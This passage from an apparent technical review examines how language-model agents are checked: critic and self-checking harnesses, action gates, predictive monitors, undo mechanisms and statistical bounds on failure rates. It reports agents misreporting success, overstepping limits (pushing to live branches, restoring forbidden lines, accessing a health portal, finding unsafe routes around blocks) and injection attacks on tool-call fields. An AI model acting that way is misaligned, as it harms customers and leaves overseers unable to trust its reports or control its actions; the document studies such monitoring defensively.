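| Reminders during the work (3 designs) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| Self-checking when the agent tries to finish (8 designs) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 for designs that reject the work |
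| Review by a separate critic (4 designs) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model than most of the agents. It started a fresh conversation with the task and the agent's changes. In two of the four designs, it also received a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The critic could run the program and write its own tests but was not allowed to change the work.

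In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates on lines containing an internet address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, but the critic tried a line with the date before the address and got no match. The agent revised the pattern and passed the official tests. In another task, an agent translated an old accounting program into Python. The critic tested a payment larger than the account balance and found that the new program wrote a minus sign that the old format had no room for. In both cases, the critic gave the agent a specific input that failed, so the agent could reproduce the error and fix it.

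Self-checking was less reliable. The designs in the table's third row return no verdict on the work, although Zhang and colleagues call them completion gates. When the agent first tries to finish, the harness sends a fixed message, then accepts the work the next time the agent stops. Some versions send the message earlier if time is running out. In three of the designs, the message states that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no check ran.

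These false rejections made agents do a lot more work. After receiving one version of the rejection message on Terminal-Bench, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs that received it. In a run with a different message, which asked the agent to recheck its work, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by adding content to the live branches of a repository. It left the content there and failed the task.

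The self-checking designs lowered the success rate in 27 of the 112 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and the critic designs lowered it in 5 of 56. One probable reason is that a critic can approve correct work, whereas the fixed message in a self-checking design prompts the agent to reopen everything. For most models, one run changes the success rate by about 1.2 points, so small differences mean little.

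The critic's average gain also depends heavily on a few models. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified. Without that model, the average gains from the four critic designs on that benchmark would fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points. A company should therefore test a critic with its own agent before expecting the average gain.

More review helped on average, with diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, the average success rate was 62.7% with one critic and one round, 65.6% with two rounds, and 66.1% with four. Four critics reviewing the same version gave 65.8% at 19% lower total cost than four rounds, because the agent revised only once. The effect of a second round varied by model, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

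### Visual and interactive work

Zhang and colleagues also created VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks with no automatic tests, such as building a playable game, an animated poster or a cloth simulation. Raters from an internal company data team compared a version made with one of the designs to one made without it, not knowing which was which. They judged how well each version worked and how it looked.

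The researchers report net preference, the share of comparisons a design won minus the share it lost. It was −3.2 points for instructions at the start, −3.2 for reminders, +2.7 for self-checking, and between +13.2 and +23.8 for the critic designs. The critic did better when it had to look at the rendered result and when it received only the agent's changes instead of the full record of the run.

Much of this advantage comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which had net preferences of +71.1 to +92.0 with a critic. The other six models averaged between +3.6 and +12.7. As with the readability of the billing code, these are the preferences of one group of raters.

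### A better average and a single task

The best critic design raised average success on Terminal-Bench from 55.1% to 64.6%. A company that runs thousands of tasks would get many more correct results. But more than a third of runs still failed, and the company can't tell from the average whether a particular run, such as a billing fix, was one of them.

The standard critic designs also do not give a verdict on the final work if the agent has revised it. If the critic approves the first version, the run ends. If it objects, the agent revises, and the harness accepts the next version without another review. The critic may have described a real fault that the agent then failed to fix, or fixed while introducing another. In one run, the critic correctly found that cancelled tasks did not finish cleaning up, but the agent ran out of time before it could finish fixing this.

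These designs eventually accept whatever the agent delivers, so the precision of acceptance is roughly the average success rate. Precision can exceed that rate only if the harness can reject the final version. The harness would then deliver fewer results, and its precision would depend on the α and β of that last check, which Zhang and colleagues did not report.

For the billing fix, the company could use one check to guide the revisions and another to decide whether to accept the result. A critic might read the code, run tests and return its findings for up to three rounds. The harness would keep every version so a bad revision could not overwrite an earlier good one. The harness would then run the simulated purchases described earlier, whose results the agent had never seen.

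The simulation could still accept a wrong fix, but the agent could not have written the code to fit the simulation's results. If the fix fails and the harness sends the result back for another revision, the simulation becomes part of the loop, and a later pass is weaker evidence than a pass on the first run. The company could instead give the failed fix to a programmer, who may discover that the fault is in a system the agent cannot change.

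## Stopping, undoing and detecting actions: the effect of when a check runs

If a checker rejects the billing fix before release, the company loses some time and no customer notices. But if the agent refunds thirty customers when it should have refunded three, a check that runs after the payment provider has sent the money may correctly find the mistake, and the company still has to ask 27 people to pay it back.

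### Three moments for a check

| When the check runs | What the checker can know | What it can prevent | What the company can still repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The log so far, the current state and the proposed call, but not its result | The action itself | Nothing has happened yet |
| Right after the action | The result of the call and the new state | Further actions that build on the mistake | Reversible actions, while little depends on them |
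| After the run | The complete log, the final state and any missing steps | Acceptance of the work | The same actions, though other people may already rely on them |

A later check has more evidence to work with but fewer ways to act on it. A gate that checks "refund order 1182, $40" before it is issued can compare the order with the list of double charges, but it cannot determine whether the provider will complete the refund. A check right after each refund would stop the agent after the first wrong one. A check after the run can find that one of the three customers never got a refund, which no check of a single call would reveal.

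### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

A gate on single actions resembles an execution monitor, which checks each action before a program performs it and either allows the action or stops the program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

The reason is that the monitor must decide whether to stop a run using only the actions so far. To enforce a requirement, it must stop every violating run at some step, and it would stop any other run with the same beginning at the same step. If one of those other runs would have gone on to satisfy the requirement, the monitor has stopped an acceptable run. It can avoid this only if every violation has a point after which no continuation is acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the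 result as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and no acceptable run may have an unacceptable beginning.

Monitors still cannot enforce some safety properties. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. The monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. For example, no monitor can enforce "every customer gets an answer within an hour" by stopping the agent, because a harness can observe that an hour has passed without an answer but cannot stop the hour from passing.

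A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions or insert its own. Suppose a notice to the customer must follow every refund. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this rule, because stopping the agent after a refund guarantees that no notice follows. A monitor that can suppress actions can hold the refund until the agent has written the notice, then release both. If the agent never writes the notice, the refund is never issued and the rule still holds. A monitor that can insert actions could also send a standard notice itself.

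Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. For example, an agent cannot report the provider's confirmation number for a refund that the harness has not yet sent. To insert an action, the harness must be able to determine which action is needed, which is easy for a standard notice but not for a bug fix.

### A gate for the telecom agent

In 30 of the 456 runs in the telecom audit described earlier, the agent restored a suspended line after reading that its contract had ended. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* restates the rule against this in a form that a gate can apply. When the agent proposes to restore a line, the gate blocks the call if the log already contains an ended-contract record for that line. The restated rule is equivalent to the original on a completed run, but the gate can evaluate it when the agent makes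 the call.

Huang tested the gate by replaying the restoration calls from the recorded runs, and it refused all 30. In one run, the agent had read the expired date at step 10 and restored the line at step 28, so the gate would have acted in time.

The replay did not restart the agent after a refusal, so it does not show what the agent would have done next. The agent might have transferred the customer to a human employee, repeated the call, or told the customer that the line was working. The earlier results on the other 19 rules do not apply to the gated system either, because its runs would differ from the recorded ones and nobody has collected them.

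Another telecom rule requires a diagnostic after every fix to the customer's device. The agent broke it in 23 of the 435 runs where it applied. A gate cannot enforce this rule, because refusing calls does not make the agent run a diagnostic. It could refuse each new fix until the agent has tested the previous one, but this would not cover the last fix of the run. A gate on finishing, such as the one in MENTOR, would cover that one, although the agent might run out of time before it complied. The harness could run the diagnostic itself if it had access to the device, but in this benchmark customers carry out many of the checks on their own phones.

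### When a gate is exact

Huang claims that the restoration gate is exact, meaning that it makes no mistakes in either direction, only under certain conditions.

Every relevant call, including calls by subagents, has to pass through the gate. If the agent can also restore a line by editing the company's database from a command line, that edit bypasses the gate.

The state the gate checks must not change before the action runs. Suppose a gate allows a refund only if the billing database shows no earlier refund for the order. The agent sends two refund calls at once, the gate checks both before either has gone through, and the customer gets the money twice. The harness can prevent this by locking the order while it checks and executes each call. A similar problem arises if a gate approves a script and the agent changes the file before the harness runs it.

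Finally, the gate needs the relevant history. If the harness shortens the log and drops the record that the contract ended, the gate will allow the restoration. Even with the full log, the gate enforces only the version of the rule about recorded status.

Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that gates actions can prevent every harmful action without stopping any acceptable run, provided that somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each one. The monitor only has to recognise the next action, whereas a guard that has only a program's text faces the limit described earlier.

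This advantage disappears when the harm lies in the content. Sending an email is the same action whether or not the attached program is harmful, so a check before sending has to assess the program itself, and the same limit applies. If the recipient runs the program under a separate monitor, that monitor can still block the actions on its list.

### Intervening before a rule is broken

AgentSpec, a system from 2025, checks an agent's current or next action against rules. If the action would break one, AgentSpec can ask the user, prompt the model to reconsider, or take a preset action such as stopping the agent. These responses may come late. For example, if a household robot picks up a fork, puts it in a microwave and switches the microwave on, only the last step creates the hazard, so the check may not intervene until then.

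Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro²Guard*, try to intervene earlier by predicting where a run is heading. Their system describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. It counts how often past runs moved from each situation to each other one and estimates the probabilities of these moves. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The risk in state s is then

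risk(s) = sum over next states t of P(t | s) × risk(t),

where the unsafe state has a risk of 1 and a safely finished task has a risk of 0. Calculating such probabilities from a model is called probabilistic model checking. In the fork example, the risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 0.05, the system intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on.

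Wang and Sun compared the two approaches on simulated household tasks. A run could complete its task and still pass through an unsafe state, so the two columns overlap.

| Protection | Runs that reached an unsafe state | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| Prediction, stop at a risk of 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Prediction, stop at a risk of 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
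| Prediction, ask the model to reconsider at 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe runs, largely by stopping most runs before they finished. At a threshold of 0.5, prediction did worse than AgentSpec on both measures. The abstract's figure of up to 80.4% task completion is the ratio of 47.74% to the unguarded agent's 59.38%, so fewer than half of the runs completed their tasks.

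The system also predicted every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead, when the alarm threshold was 0.3. At 0.7, it predicted only one of the seven. Frequent alarms may explain some of the lower threshold's success. In the collision scenario, the estimated risk was already over 40% with no priority vehicle or pedestrian ahead, so a threshold of 0.3 would trigger an alarm even then.

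The estimates need a lot of data. In a worked example with ten states, keeping the error within five percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 1,087 observed moves from one of the states. The guarantee applies to future runs only if they resemble the recorded ones, and they may not once the company changes the model or its tasks.

### Gates whose rules come from a model

Users rarely write a gate's rules for each task. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses language models to write them. One model translates the user's instruction into a formal goal. Another turns the goal into a sequence of tool calls, writes the conditions that must hold before and after each call, and lists dangerous patterns in the input. The system then uses Prolog, a language for logical rules, to check each proposed action against this plan. It can approve the action, ask the user to confirm it, request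 a revision or reject it.

In their example, the user writes "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The resulting plan has the agent check the balance and ask the user to confirm before making the transfer. But the plan requires only that the balance is known, and never compares it with $1,000. If the balance is $600, the transfer goes ahead unless the user notices and refuses to confirm it. Prolog applies the rule correctly, but the models left out part of the user's condition when they wrote the rule.

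Once the checker has approved an action, it also records the step's expected result as true without reading the state to confirm it. Its lists of dangerous patterns match exact text, so a different command that deletes the same files would pass.

On 144 tasks with emulated tools, the share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. A separate model, GPT-4o, did the scoring. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which model ran the agents, so a stronger agent could explain some of the gain. The checker approved about half of the 1,081 proposed actions outright, returned 27% for revision and rejected ten.

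Agents corrected 68% of the blocked actions after feedback. After three failed attempts, however, an agent can take its last proposed action unless that action is its final answer. A gate that allows this cannot guarantee that a forbidden action never runs, but one that kept blocking would probably leave more tasks unfinished.

A gate can also rely on a model to interpret the situation. A rule such as "risky actions need approval" can be simple to apply once something has decided that an action is risky and that a message counts as approval. If a model makes those decisions, the gate can apply the rule exactly and still give the wrong result because the model was wrong. Huang notes that papers on languages for writing such rules report errors in this interpretation step.

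Blocking actions may also lead an agent to take other unsafe ones. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-Bench study in which the checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the RefineAct results conflict with it on helpfulness. A company should therefore measure how many tasks its agent completes safely, as well as how many actions the gate blocks.

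### Reversing and compensating

If a check runs after the action, the company's options depend on what the agent did. The company can reverse some actions by restoring the earlier state. For example, a harness can restore a file if it saved the old version, and a database can discard a group of changes that it has not yet made permanent.

Other actions allow only compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the company can try to charge the card again, but the customer sees both transactions and the bank may decline the second. An airline may let a passenger cancel a booking but keep a fee. Compensation can also fail or go to the wrong person, so it needs its own check.

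Some effects cannot be undone. A customer cannot unread a message. If the agent publishes a confidential file, the company can take it down but cannot recall the copies other people have made. The company can send a correction or warn those affected, which may limit the harm but does not restore the earlier state.

Actions also get harder to undo over time. Suppose the agent overwrites a customer's address at 10:00 and the customer adds a phone number at 10:05. Restoring the 9:59 version of the whole record would delete the phone number. The harness would have to restore only the address, and by then the company may have sent a parcel to the wrong address.

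Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed designing agents around undo in *GoEx* (2024). They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result, so the software running the agent should let them reverse it, and should limit the possible damage where it cannot. Later systems apply parts of this idea:

- In 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code that return files to their state before the agent's edits. At launch they did not cover changes made through shell commands.
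- *STRATUS* (2025), a system of agents that repair cloud services, undoes a repair that makes the service worse and then tries again.
- *Atomix* (2026) delays the effects of tool calls where it can. If the task fails, it compensates for effects that have already reached outside systems.

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. A harness could hold the agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes while a checker reads them. This also delays replies, so it suits notices better than a live conversation with a customer.

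### Verdicts that expire

A check describes the state at the time the check runs, so a correct verdict can become wrong if the state changes afterwards.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that repair faults in running business software. In one modified task, an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. One agent configuration ran 17 times each on the modified and ordinary versions. It repaired the ordinary fault every time. On the modified version, it reported the fault resolved in 11 runs and unresolved in six.

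Before each of the 11 false reports, the agent saw a test write to the database succeed, but the fault returned less than a second later. The benchmark's own checks, which observed the system under continuing traffic, marked all 11 runs as failures. The experiment used an artificial fault to test the checks, so 11 in 17 is not an estimate of how often agents make false reports.

The benchmark's ordinary tasks show the same problem under less extreme conditions. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials across 20 tasks. In 782 failed runs, the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not survive a restart or the next event that triggered the fault. To find such cases, the benchmark stops the agent, runs traffic for another 180 seconds, and then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again.

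Having the agent wait longer does not seem to be enough. Among runs in which the agent had made every change in the reference solution, 69.6% passed if it changed nothing more, compared with 53.0% if it made further changes. Some agents may have kept working because they saw that something was still wrong, so the extra changes may not explain the whole difference. But a harness can avoid the risk of harmful extra changes by waiting itself, after the agent has lost access.

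The right waiting time depends on how the fault returns. Three minutes is long enough to catch a fault that returns every second, but not one that returns only when a nightly backup runs. Running the backup during the check would expose the second fault sooner. Each verdict should therefore include the time of the check and the later events it covered, such as a restart, so that the harness can determine when to repeat the check.

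### Late discovery

A post-hoc check cannot limit damage until somebody runs it and acts on the result. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the access came to light only in August. By then it was too late for a gate to block it. In a case like this, people can close the route, work out what the agent read and inform anyone affected, provided the logs still exist.

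Delay also lets mistakes accumulate. If an agent issues 40 refunds a day and one in 20 goes to the wrong person, each daily check finds two wrong refunds, while a check after 60 days finds 120. By then, some of the recipients will have spent the money or closed their accounts. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it may also be unable to determine what happened in the first 30 days.

For the three billing refunds, the company could use a gate that allows refunds only on the three listed orders, only for the exact amount of each duplicate charge, and locks each order during the call. The harness would read the provider's reply after every refund and stop the agent if the recipient or amount differed. The company would still need to query the provider afterwards, as described above.

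## How much a record without failures proves

Suppose the agent has handled several hundred refunds, and the harness has checked every run without finding a mistake. Each check covered only its own run, so concluding that future runs will also go well is a statistical inference. The company can calculate how strongly the record supports it.

### The bound from a clean record

Let f be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

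(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of runs the company needs for the last row to about 47,400. It needs fewer runs if it accepts less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, rules out a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence with about 45 clean runs.

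The 95% confidence level means that an agent that fails more than 1% of the time will produce 299 clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent with such a record has a 95% probability of failing less than 1% of the time. That probability also depends on what the company knew about the agent beforehand.

A clean record is also weak evidence for choosing between two low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, because each clean trial multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.99/0.995.

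### Several runs of the same task

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* reports a telecom audit in which the agent followed the rule of one tool call per message in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.66%. But the runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If a task gives the agent no reason to make two calls at once, four attempts without a violation are little more evidence than one. The paper therefore counts tasks instead of runs, which raises the bound to 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or about 2.6%.

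Strictly, 2.6% is a bound on the share of tasks where at least one of the four attempts breaks the rule. The share of single runs that break it cannot be higher, so the bound covers them too. A tighter bound might be justified if attempts at the same task were only loosely related, but we cannot estimate how closely violations are related from a record that contains none.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) has the same problem. The researchers reran coding agents' solutions under restricted conditions to see whether any lost its verdict, and none of the 281 they could evaluate did. Only some of these solutions, from 25 tasks, were exposed to the restriction. If those solutions are independent, the upper bound on the share that would lose their verdicts is 4.95%. The upper bound on the share of tasks with at least one lost verdict is 11.29%. If the 13 relevant solutions that the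 researchers could not evaluate all count as lost verdicts, the bound for solutions rises to 27.17%.

Running more attempts at the same tasks would not have solved this. The researchers had 91 relevant tasks, and even without a failure on any of them, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3.24% when counting tasks rather than attempts, still above their 3% threshold.

These bounds also assume that the tasks are a random sample of those the agent will face, which a published benchmark usually isn't. And they cover only the rule as written. In all 181 runs where the rule applied, the telecom agent checked the customer's data usage before every sale of extra data. In one of those runs, it read that the customer had plenty left and sold the $2 top-up described earlier anyway.

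### Failures the checker misses

A run that the checker doesn't flag may still contain a failure. Let f be the share of runs that fail, and c the share of those failures that the checker flags. If the checker never flags a correct run, it flags a share c × f of all runs, so dividing an upper bound on that share by c gives an upper bound on f.

In a test described earlier, Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates missed 23.3% of broken files, so c was 76.7%. If the telecom checker caught the same share of violations, its bound would rise from 2.6% to about 3.4% (2.6% / 0.767).

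This correction treats the catch rate c as known, but the 76.7% estimate comes from only 60 files. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as about 66%, which would raise the bound to about 3.9%. Each of the two estimates can be wrong 5% of the time, so the company could claim only 90% confidence in the result.

The catch rate c also has to hold for the kind of failure being bounded. The telecom monitor trained on outcome scores missed all 30 forbidden restorations, so c was zero for those failures, and no number of runs without an alarm would bound their rate. A company can estimate c by having people review runs that the checker passed, but if failures are rare, the sample may contain none. The company would then need to plant failures, which may differ from the agent's natural mistakes.

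A model judge usually flags some correct runs as well. If it does so at a false-alarm rate a, then

share of runs flagged = a + (c − a) × f.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose a judge flags 80% of failures and 5% of correct runs, and the company wants to show that fewer than 3% of runs fail. It must then show that the judge flags fewer than 5% + 75% × 3%, or 7.25%, of runs. The method estimates a and c on a small set with correct labels, then applies the adjusted limit to a larger set that only the judge has labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly combines the two kinds of label to estimate the failure rate itself. If c is close to a, the judge flags failed and correct runs about equally often, so its flags provide almost no information about f.

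### The missing compliance term

Even an excellent bound on failed outcomes does not limit how often the agent breaks the rules on the way to a good one. A customer may receive the correct refund although the agent skipped the identity check. Huang calls what is needed here the missing compliance term:

P(violation) ≤ P(failed outcome) + P(violation in a run with a passing outcome).

Every violation occurs either in a run that failed the outcome check or in one that passed it. The first term covers violations in failed runs, but the company needs separate evidence about violations in runs that passed. Without that evidence, it can't rule out that the agent succeeds at every task and breaks a rule each time.

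The second term was large in the telecom audit. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 160 broke at least one rule, not counting the formatting rule. Some of these breaches may have harmed nobody, but the outcome check could not detect any of them.

Checking more outcomes, or predicting them better, does not reduce the missing term. To bound it, the company has to check runs with passing outcomes for rule violations. If it shows that at most 2% of runs have failed outcomes and at most 3% have passing outcomes but violate a rule, each at 97.5% confidence, then at most 5% of runs have a violation, at 95% confidence. The two bounds add, as do their 2.5% chances of error, whether or not the estimates are independent. The company can combine bounds on several rules in the same way, as long as they concern the same system and the same kind of work.

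### Tasks with many steps

If steps fail independently, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 99% completes all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Without independence, the probability is at least 80%, because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the 20 individual 1% chances. It is 80% if no run contains more than one failed step, and 99% if all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs.

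Checking each step can raise the success rate considerably. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps and the agent then redoes them correctly. An error remains in 0.1% of steps, so at least 98% of runs succeed. A check at the end with the same catch rate would also leave about 2% of runs wrong and accepted, but it would reject another 16% after the agent had done all the work. Step checks do produce more false rejects. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently, a third of runs contain at least one needless repair. The harness still needs a final check for steps the agent left out.

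The opposite mistake is to check only the final answer. Opoku and Banahene (2026) point out in *ToolChain-CRC* that an answer can look acceptable even when the agent retrieved the wrong document or trusted a faulty tool result. A score based only on the answer gives no bound on such errors unless they reliably affect the score.

A company may also test the steps of a task separately and try to infer how often the agent will complete the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this inference for dangerous tasks, which the developer hopes the agent cannot finish. Evaluators divide the task into stages, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and record whether it completes the stage. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. The developer wants to conclude, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most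 a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

How much a record without failures proves depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts at single stages, by the researchers' analytic bound, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps every stage it has passed.

The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption, and a limit on the agent's average chance of passing each stage is not enough. Suppose that in 10% of attempts at a two-stage task, the agent has a hint that gets it through both stages, and that without the hint it fails both. It will then pass each stage in 10% of separate tests. If the stages were independent, it would complete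 the whole task 1% of the time, but it completes it 10% of the time.

### A test that runs alongside the agent

A harness can ask a model judge for a score after every step and stop the run when the score looks bad. Each extra step gives a correct run another chance to trigger an alarm, so a threshold that works for one check may stop far too many correct runs over twenty. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set a threshold that limits false alarms over the whole run. Their method works as follows:

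1. Collect completed runs with the judge's score after each step, and label each run as successful or unsuccessful. Split them into two sets.
2. On the first set, train a small classifier for each step that estimates from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Convert its estimate into a ratio M, which measures how much more common these scores are in unsuccessful runs than in successful ones. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, M = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6.
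3. In the second set, take the successful runs and record the highest M that each one reached at any step.
4. Sort these maxima and choose one as the threshold. With 100 successful runs and a limit of 10% on false alarms at 95% confidence, the method takes the 96th smallest. The 90th might seem the obvious choice, but it would be too low for more than half of all possible calibration sets.
5. During a new run, calculate M after every step and raise an alarm the first time it exceeds the threshold.

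Using the maxima makes the guarantee cover the whole run, because M exceeds the threshold at some step exactly when its maximum does. With 95% confidence in the calibration, at most 10% of future successful runs will trigger an alarm. This guarantee requires at least 29 successful runs in the second set, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%, the same calculation as for a clean record. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

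The method assumes that the labels are correct and that future successful runs are independent draws from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The limit on false alarms holds even if steps within a run depend on each other or the judge is poor, but with a poor judge the test will catch few bad runs.

As described, the method limits how often the harness stops correct work. To limit false accepts, Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the roles of successful and unsuccessful runs. The harness would then accept a run only after strong evidence of success, and it would need enough labelled failures to calibrate the threshold.

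On questions that require combining several sources, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, the test flagged 78% of unsuccessful runs and 31% of successful ones. The judge's raw scores caught 84% of unsuccessful runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. The tasks were question answering and mathematics, so a company would have to measure the catch rate again for an agent that edits code or issues refunds.

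*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that skips the last step of calibration, relying on the estimated ratios instead of calibrating the threshold on recorded maxima. On mathematics problems, this variant exceeded its false-alarm limit at the 5% and 10% settings with one of two models. A single calibrated threshold on the judge's raw score did about as well as the more complicated tests and detected errors earlier. The quality of the score made a larger difference than the choice of test. Monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset with a classifier trained for that data, but under 80% on another dataset with a general-purpose classifier.

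### Guarantees on average

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold whose error rate on new cases stays below a target. They assume that the cases are exchangeable, which means that any order of the past cases and the next one is equally likely. Opoku and Banahene apply this to complete runs. Their method gives each run a risk score and accepts it if the score is below a threshold. It chooses the largest threshold for which

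(1 + number of past runs accepted but wrong) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 199 past runs and a target of 2%, the threshold may let through at most three wrong runs. The formula adds 1 to this count, as if the next run would also be wrong and get through, which makes four in 200, or 2%.

Schirmer and colleagues explain that this guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound because it holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The company has only one, which may be unusually favourable. The conformal formula requires 99 past runs with no wrong acceptances for a target of 1%, whereas ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 such runs.

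The 2% is also a share of all runs, including those the harness rejects. If the harness accepts only one run in ten, 2% of all runs could be 20% of the accepted ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives when it can abstain, which is closer to what a user of accepted work wants to know.

A low average violation rate can hide a high rate in a rare and dangerous case. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which text from an email or web page changes a field in an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields allows violations in up to roughly 8% of these (1% / 0.12). In one benchmark, a method with an overall limit of 10% had a violation rate of only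 2.9% across all fields, yet it let through every attacked field that determined where an action went.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field, but each kind then needs its own record. With n examples, the smallest limit the method can certify is 1/(n + 1). Fields for passwords and other credentials had at most 22 examples per calibration set, too few for a limit of 1%, so the method has to pool them with other high-risk fields. Fields from the same run may also be related, so n examples can provide less evidence than n independent ones would, as with the four attempts at each telecom task.

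### When the record stops applying

Huang defines a deployment as a particular model with its settings, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment (including the users and their tasks). Changing any of these can change the runs, so a clean record for the old deployment does not by itself give a bound for the new one. This applies even when the change is an improvement, such as the gate on forbidden restorations described earlier.

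An upper bound on the failure rate can be far too low when the cases change. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no false accepts when they tested their gates on a first set of broken files, which gave a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the false-accept rate. When they then tested a new kind of file, the rate was 23.3%.

Attackers deliberately change the cases an agent faces. If attacks appear in 1% of emails and half of them succeed, the agent misbehaves on 0.5% of emails. If attacks rise to 10% of emails, that rate rises to 5% without any change to the agent. Attackers can also look for attacks that succeed more often. A company should therefore report how often attacks succeed separately from the overall failure rate. Even a low success rate for known attacks does not limit how often new ones could succeed.

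Some methods try to adapt to change. Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. This shrinks the effective size of the record, and their guarantee depends on an assumption about how quickly risk changes as runs become less similar. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses models that keep updating during use. Its method is meant to limit errors among accepted outputs at every point in time, not only in the long run. If conditions have changed and nobody has recalibrated the thresholds, Rahman and colleagues report how the method performed but do not call the result a certificate.

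### The case at hand

Suppose the billing agent has delivered 300 independent fixes and none has failed. At 95% confidence, its failure rate on such work is at most about 1%. But the double-charge fix has to handle two requests arriving at almost the same time, and only eight of the 300 earlier fixes involved anything similar. With no failures in eight cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 31%. If the company counts only fixes for this fault in this service, there are no earlier cases to use.

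Both bounds are valid for their own group of fixes, and the statistics do not determine which group the new fix belongs to. The record can help the company decide how much to check, but the company still has to send the two requests to the new code and count the charges to find out whether this fix works.
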